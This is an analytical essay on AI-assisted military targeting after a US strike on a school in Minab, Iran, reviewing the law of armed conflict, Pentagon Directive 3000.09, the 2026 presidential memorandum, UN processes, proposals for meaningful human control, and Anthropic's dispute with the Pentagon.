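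DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026) reports that initial analyses by Human Rights Watch, The New York Times, CNN and the BBC all pointed to the US military as responsible for the strike. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said the military knew from the first reports that it had carried out strikes in the area but needed time to confirm that a school had been hit. About four months after the strike, Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and still didn't think the United States was responsible.

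Bloomberg's sources said in September that the review had been nearly complete for months. They later said senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced one. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. In 2021, by comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit that a drone strike in Kabul had killed ten civilians and to explain what had happened.

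Delay harms the families and can also leave similar errors uncorrected while strikes continue. The United States went on to hit thousands more targets in Iran. If other entries in the same database were just as old, analysts needed to learn quickly how this one had stayed in the database. They could have started checking similar sites before anyone assigned blame.

### What the law required of the people who checked

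A school is a civilian object unless an armed force uses it for military purposes. It does not lose that status because it is close to a base or because some pupils' fathers were Guard officers. Iran may have failed in its duty to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible, but that would not release the attacker from the duty to verify the target.

A recent satellite image would have been an easy and obvious way to check what the Minab building was. The target could not move, so the attackers could have taken it off the first day's list and examined it later. The building had stood in the same place for years, which makes one possible American legal defense much weaker. A lawyer might argue that a surprise attack loses much of its value if planners postpone targets, and that time and resources affect what is feasible. This argument could excuse a hurried check of a missile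 battery that was about to fire.

A harder legal question is whether a government can make a precaution infeasible by its own choices. The one remaining civilian-harm specialist at Central Command could not have reviewed 1,000 sites in a few days. If feasibility depends only on the staff available at the time, a government could reduce its legal duty by dismissing the people who carry it out. The obligation to take constant care to spare civilians is a good reason to reject that reading and to judge planning and staffing as well as the final approval. Amnesty concluded that the United States had failed to take feasible precautions, according to Ground News.

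The officer who approved the strike may never have heard of the analyst's 2019 finding, and the law judges an individual commander by the information reasonably available at the time. But the finding was in an American government system, and the United States can hardly use its unconnected databases as an excuse for not knowing about it. An officer could therefore be innocent of any crime even if the state violated its duty to verify.

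The UN mission went further, EconoTimes reports, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian object. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. A person who aims at a building honestly believing it is a barracks intends the attack but is mistaken about the target. Prosecutors would have to show that someone knew about the school, or persuade a court that recklessness is enough, a point on which lawyers disagree. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) emphasizes prevention, arguing that the law of armed conflict requires people to learn from the strike and reform what failed.

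Planners who had correct information about the school could still have attacked the naval base, but they would have had to remove the school from the targets and count the children as possible victims of strikes on nearby targets. Knowing about the school would also have given them a reason to consider smaller weapons or an attack at night, when the classrooms were empty.

### A new check in the software

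After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reexamines the intelligence behind a target and, according to the company, can "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan takes this as an acknowledgment of the gap the investigators described. The addition suggests that software could have performed the check that Central Command's staff thought they already had. It doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since a company can improve a product that worked as agreed.

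Flagging targets that may rest on outdated records seems a good use of prediction, because false alarms do little harm. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 proposed targets rest on outdated records, and that the software catches 4 of them but wrongly questions 5 percent of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 54 warnings, of which 50 would be false. Checking them all at 20 minutes each would take 18 hours. A false warning here only leads a reviewer to check another image, whereas a targeting model with the same proportion of wrong flags would be disastrous if people acted on them without checking.

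The remaining outdated record would be among the 946 targets without a warning, and reviewers might trust it more than before. They would need to keep checking a random sample of those targets to find out what the software misses. The function also can't compare a record with information it can't access. If the 2019 finding had stayed in its separate system and nobody had loaded a recent image, even the improved Maven could have listed the school as a naval building without a warning.

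The Minab strike doesn't show how many other records are wrong. The White House said all of the more than 13,000 targets were legitimate, but news organizations documented the destruction of civilian facilities. If one target in 1,000 had rested on a similarly outdated entry, there would have been 13 such strikes. Most would have killed far fewer people than the one at Minab, and outsiders might never have investigated them.

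## What governments and suppliers have committed themselves to

The Pentagon already had a published policy on human judgment over the use of force when Maven recommended the Minab site for the first day of strikes. On a plain reading, the policy did not apply to Maven, because the policy covers weapons and Maven is software that makes recommendations to people.

Official texts are good evidence of what a government promised but weak evidence of what its forces did. The Israeli military's published rules require an independent assessment of every target, but some of its officers described perfunctory checks. The wording of a promise still matters because it determines whether the promise covers computer-generated advice, what the person using that advice must do, and who checks compliance.

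### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

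The rule applies to designers. An officer who approved every target without review would not break this rule, but she would break another one in the directive, which requires users to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. The directive sets no number for "appropriate", such as a minimum time per target. This flexibility is sensible because a ship's crew under missile attack can't take as long as a planner choosing a bridge to strike next week. But it also lets an official cut the review of a building from twenty minutes to one and call both appropriate.

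Other parts of the directive are more exact. Trained operators must be able to understand the screen readily, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before units receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive weapons that people supervise do not need these approvals.

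The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters greatly for advisory software. Suppose Maven draws a box around a truck, an officer confirms it after two seconds, and a guided missile destroys it. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, however quickly or carefully she did so. If the software had picked the truck and fired without her, the whole system would have needed both rounds of senior approval.

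Nearly all the checking happens inside the Pentagon. DiNapoli (2026) notes a partial exception in *The End of the Loop*: the law requires the department's testing office to report to Congress on whether tests were adequate and whether the equipment works.

People often assume the directive contains more than it does. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the official in charge of the revision said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the earlier version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. Officials used it anyway. DiNapoli quotes a colonel who told reporters in 2021 that his office had no authority to take the human out of the loop for defenses against small drones. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the department's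 chief AI officer, said "I don't think that's possible anymore" about always having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", so it doesn't apply to systems that only give advice. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, illustrates the effect with three technologies that the Army tested in 2020. TITAN combines data from many sources, Prometheus recognizes threats in that data and computes their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches them to weapons. Together they carry out most of the steps from sensor to strike, but the directive covers none of them because none is a weapon. It also excludes unguided munitions, so if the strike comes from a gun firing ordinary shells, the directive doesn't cover that either.

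The Pentagon's ethical principles of February 2020 apply to all of the department's AI, including systems that give advice. They require personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and every system to have "explicit, well-defined uses". But they don't name an official who must sign off on a target-nomination system before it goes into service. DiNapoli concludes that if the Pentagon had a system like Israel's Gospel, no public rules would govern it unless it was part of a weapon.

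### The changes of 2026

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 would require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that this order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. The phrase covers both advice and weapons, but it sets no requirements for the person who decides. It removes any limit stricter than the law, and the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge what the law permits.

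On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This does not require anyone to understand a target nomination, which could pass through every proper level of command in a minute and still comply. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders at every level also remain personally accountable. That establishes who will answer for a mistake but does not give commanders any means to prevent it.

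The June memorandum also revoked President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes. The framework accompanying Biden's memorandum contained one of the few official American rules to mention advice. It forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the rule to on-screen warnings as well as the launch order. The Pentagon has published nothing as explicit for ordinary targeting.

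A week after the new memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision support systems' targeting recommendations. He also asked which civilian-harm staff were responsible for dealing with such systems. He argued, on largely military grounds, that allies might close their bases or airspace after an accident and that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause one.

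Outside experts disagree about how much to change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead. CSIS's proposal would matter more for advisory software, because Maven would still fall outside a tighter definition of an autonomous weapon. The update was due by 3 September. If a new version still excludes systems that are not weapons, yearly reviews will keep the rules for weapons current, but target nomination will remain outside them.

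### Two processes at the United Nations

The same gap exists internationally. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* quotes the latest characterization from the governmental experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. It covers combinations of weapons and other components that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Lavender and Maven contain no weapon, and a human intervenes in their use. Either fact puts them outside the characterization, which does not require the intervention to be thoughtful.

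The experts have a draft known as the rolling text. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) list responsible chains of command, audit trails and ways of investigating harmful incidents among the measures that states commonly agree on. These measures would be relevant to advisory software too, but the group's mandate covers only weapons. States have not agreed on what the human must do. According to Villar, some ask for "appropriate" involvement, the word used in the American directive, and others ask for "meaningful" control.

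The General Assembly has a separate process on AI in the military domain. It adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2024, and a later one, resolution 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

| | Experts' talks on autonomous weapons | General Assembly process on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover advice? | No, if an operator intervenes | Yes, along with logistics, training and much else |
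| What must the person do? | Governments still have to agree | Nothing specific |
| What has it produced? | A draft, the rolling text | Resolutions and exchanges of views |
| Who checks? | Undecided | Nobody |

Decision support is therefore excluded from a forum that is preparing rules and included in one that is not. Several groups of states have also issued declarations on "responsible" military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the June exchanges, criticizes such language as too abstract and warns that it can obscure states' existing obligations.

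The line between the two subjects is also hard to draw in practice. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defense system, which lets an operator decide whether to engage a target in manual mode and engages it unaided in automatic mode. Changing the mode can therefore put the same battery within or outside the scope of the weapons talks, although its classification software makes the same mistakes in both modes.

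### Proposals for closing the gap

Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compare autonomous weapons with advisory software to find out whether they need the same rules. An autonomous weapon acts only during a mission, whereas advisory software can influence everything from the target list to the damage assessment. A weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, but the same mistake by advisory software kills no one unless somebody believes it and acts on it. Limits on a weapon's area, running time and target types are therefore useful, but they do little about a misleading recommendation. For advisory software, the important thing is whether the user can challenge, correct or disregard the recommendation.

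The timing of the legal judgment also differs. The user of an autonomous weapon judges an attack before launch and has to foresee what the weapon will do, while the user of advisory software judges it after the software has run, using information the software has selected and arranged.

Blanchard and Bruun see three ways forward and leave the choice to governments:

1. States could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons. Negotiators there have a decade of relevant experience, but they would have to treat only the small share of advisory software that most resembles weapons or widen their subject until the discussion became superficial.
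2. States could start a dedicated process. It could draw on lessons from civilian AI, but delegates would first have to agree on its scope, and it might produce rules that contradict those for weapons.
3. States could address decision support only as part of general talks on military AI. This is flexible, but unlikely to produce detailed safeguards.

The first option looks unpromising because negotiators who still disagree about the human role in using weapons have little reason to reopen the scope of their talks. A dedicated group could keep its task manageable by starting with target nomination and leaving out supply and maintenance.

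DiNapoli proposes that the Pentagon adopt meaningful human control as its own standard for developing, selecting and engaging targets, without waiting for a treaty. He defines control of a system as generally meaningful if a human keeps "the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking with his own small child and a neighbor's. The father can rely on his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but he may have to take the other child's hand.

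DiNapoli also describes an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. She appears to be in control because she writes the request carefully, but he considers her control an illusion if the platform's developers don't understand how it produces the list. He thinks extensive testing can give people an understanding of a machine without knowledge of its every inner mechanism, just as Kepler could describe how the planets move long before Newton explained why.

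His trade between roles works best for narrow tasks. Engineers can test software that shoots down rockets against thousands of recorded flights, so an operator may need to do little. The trade works much less well for a building listed in a database. The school in Minab was on the list because one record was out of date, which even thorough tests of Maven's code would not have revealed. More control by the designers could not have replaced a person who looked at a recent image of the site.

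Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, want legal requirements to shape a system from the first plan onward. Planners would identify the relevant law, and designers would require explanations and audit trails. Developers would test for legal compliance as well as technical performance, and operators would learn what they are legally answerable for. Assaad and Dorsey consider models whose reasoning nobody can question unsuitable for military decisions. DiNapoli is more permissive and would accept a model that people understand only through testing. This difference matters for language models, which can give a fluent explanation that does not describe how they reached the answer.

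They also want states to repeat legal reviews. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun report the ICRC's view that this duty covers decision support that influences how armed forces use weapons. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but, according to DiNapoli, sees no legal duty to review new means and methods. A state that reviewed its advisory software only once could miss what Assaad and Dorsey call "intention creep". Their example is Maven, which began as a tool for analyzing video and which operators later used for targeting. The term may understate how deliberate this change was, because the officer who ran the project had hoped early on to use it for strikes.

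Assaad and Dorsey expect their method to result in lawful systems, but they concede that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal review, because the main problem was how the army used them. A useful review would therefore have to cover how many people check the targets, how long they have and the threshold for nominating a target, and be repeated whenever a commander changed any of these.

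NATO's research organization published a report on meaningful human control in January 2026, and GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* lists its main findings. The researchers think control depends on people, machines and organizations together, and that armies have to maintain it for as long as they use a system. They offer 17 approaches, including technical design practices, measures of situational awareness and training. Treating control this broadly fits the evidence from the Patriot shootdowns, where training, radio equipment and software all contributed. But the report is research and commits no member state to anything, so an army could adopt only the cheapest few approaches and still claim to be following it.

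Human Rights Watch makes the strictest proposal. With the campaign Stop Killer Robots, it calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and for governments to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states had met these conditions:

1. Systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unreliable data or on data gathered in violation of human rights.
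2. People keep meaningful control, which includes limiting speed and scale to what users can mentally cope with.
3. Decisions about life and death are deliberate and informed, and never automated in practice.
4. Systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and governments are open about their use and effects.

The second condition, which has no counterpart in the American directive, would oblige an army to nominate fewer targets if its reviewers couldn't keep up. Human Rights Watch also argues that a government can't excuse a failure to take precautions by citing time pressure that its own choice of method created. That argument would apply directly to a sudden order for a thousand targets.

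The phrase "as the basis" weakens the moratorium. The Israeli military already maintains that neither Gospel nor Lavender is ever the sole basis for identifying a target, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. A firmer version would specify what other evidence an officer must have and require a record of it. Even then, compliance would be difficult to verify, because inspectors can't tell from outside whether a target list came from a model or an analyst. The demand for disclosure may therefore be more useful than the moratorium.

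### The military case against strict rules

Commanders' first objection to such rules is that they slow decisions. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was responsible for defending North America, told the Senate in 2020 that people should supervise machines instead of taking every step themselves, so that forces could decide "at the speed of relevance". The British army tested a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, in Estonia in 2025 and said it cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes.

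The argument is strong for launchers that may move within minutes, but not for fixed sites such as a naval base. Speed can also harm the side that has it, as in 2003, when Patriot crews acted quickly and killed three allied airmen.

A second objection is that an army that waits for people to decide will lose to an enemy that lets machines decide. DiNapoli replies that the same reasoning would count against every restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. He is right that a disadvantage alone isn't enough reason to reject a rule. But the size of the disadvantage matters, and governments are unlikely to keep a rule they expect to make them lose a war. That is a reason to write different rules for air defense and for planned strikes on buildings.

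Supporters of military AI also argue that it can protect civilians, a benefit that a broad moratorium might prevent. Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to use it to map critical infrastructure and improve estimates of civilian harm. Assaad and Dorsey, who are skeptical of the industry's claims, accept that properly constrained AI could improve humanitarian outcomes. Rules could preserve this benefit by letting software question targets freely, for example by warning that a "barracks" has a playground, but requiring a full review when it nominates a target. The distinction isn't perfect, because a false warning can also get soldiers killed by sparing a real launcher.

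### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to accept contract changes that the Pentagon wanted. The changes would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. Arms Control Today describes the Pentagon's actions in February and March as unprecedented coercive action against a prominent American technology firm. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

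The government's position was a serious one, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a company that could switch off software during a war would have a power that no maker of artillery shells has. The June memorandum made this position part of procurement policy. Contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, and any waiver lasts at most a year. The Next Web, which still called the dispute ongoing in June, points out that a company then couldn't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. A supplier that wants limits on how its model is used now has to negotiate them before delivery, with a buyer that insists on any lawful use.

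Neither of Anthropic's refusals covered advice on targets. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Maven with Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions in the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February. If those reports are right, American forces were using Claude to help select targets during the dispute.

Villar objects that the company, by drawing its line at unsupervised weapons, implies that a person's authorization is the main safeguard. In her view, software that generates target profiles removes the context an operator needs to judge whether an attack is lawful, so the operator's approval becomes a "nominal input". She doesn't object to software that only displays information and leaves the judgment to the person.

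Villar's argument holds for an officer who has only the profile and a long queue. It is too sweeping if it means that no operator can recover the context, because an officer with an hour, the original footage and permission to refuse can still find out who lives in a house. The speed of advisory software explains its spread more simply than her view that armies turn to it to make controversial targeting look legitimate. Armies used such software decades before the controversy, though her view may describe how some officials defend it.

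The dispute shows that a contract can do little to ensure careful approval. A supplier can refuse to sell for a named purpose, and in this case the refusal started a public argument. But suppliers aren't present when officers use their models, and an officer could satisfy a clause requiring human approval with a two-second click.

### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September, less than two weeks after the deadline for the new directive, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning creates no binding commitments.

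A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but its approval does not make them law. Congress also controls the money for Maven, which is now a permanent budget program. It could make that funding depend on the Pentagon publishing how long reviewers spend on each nomination, how many they reject and which strikes the software contributed to. No directive, contract or UN text yet requires the Pentagon to publish this information.
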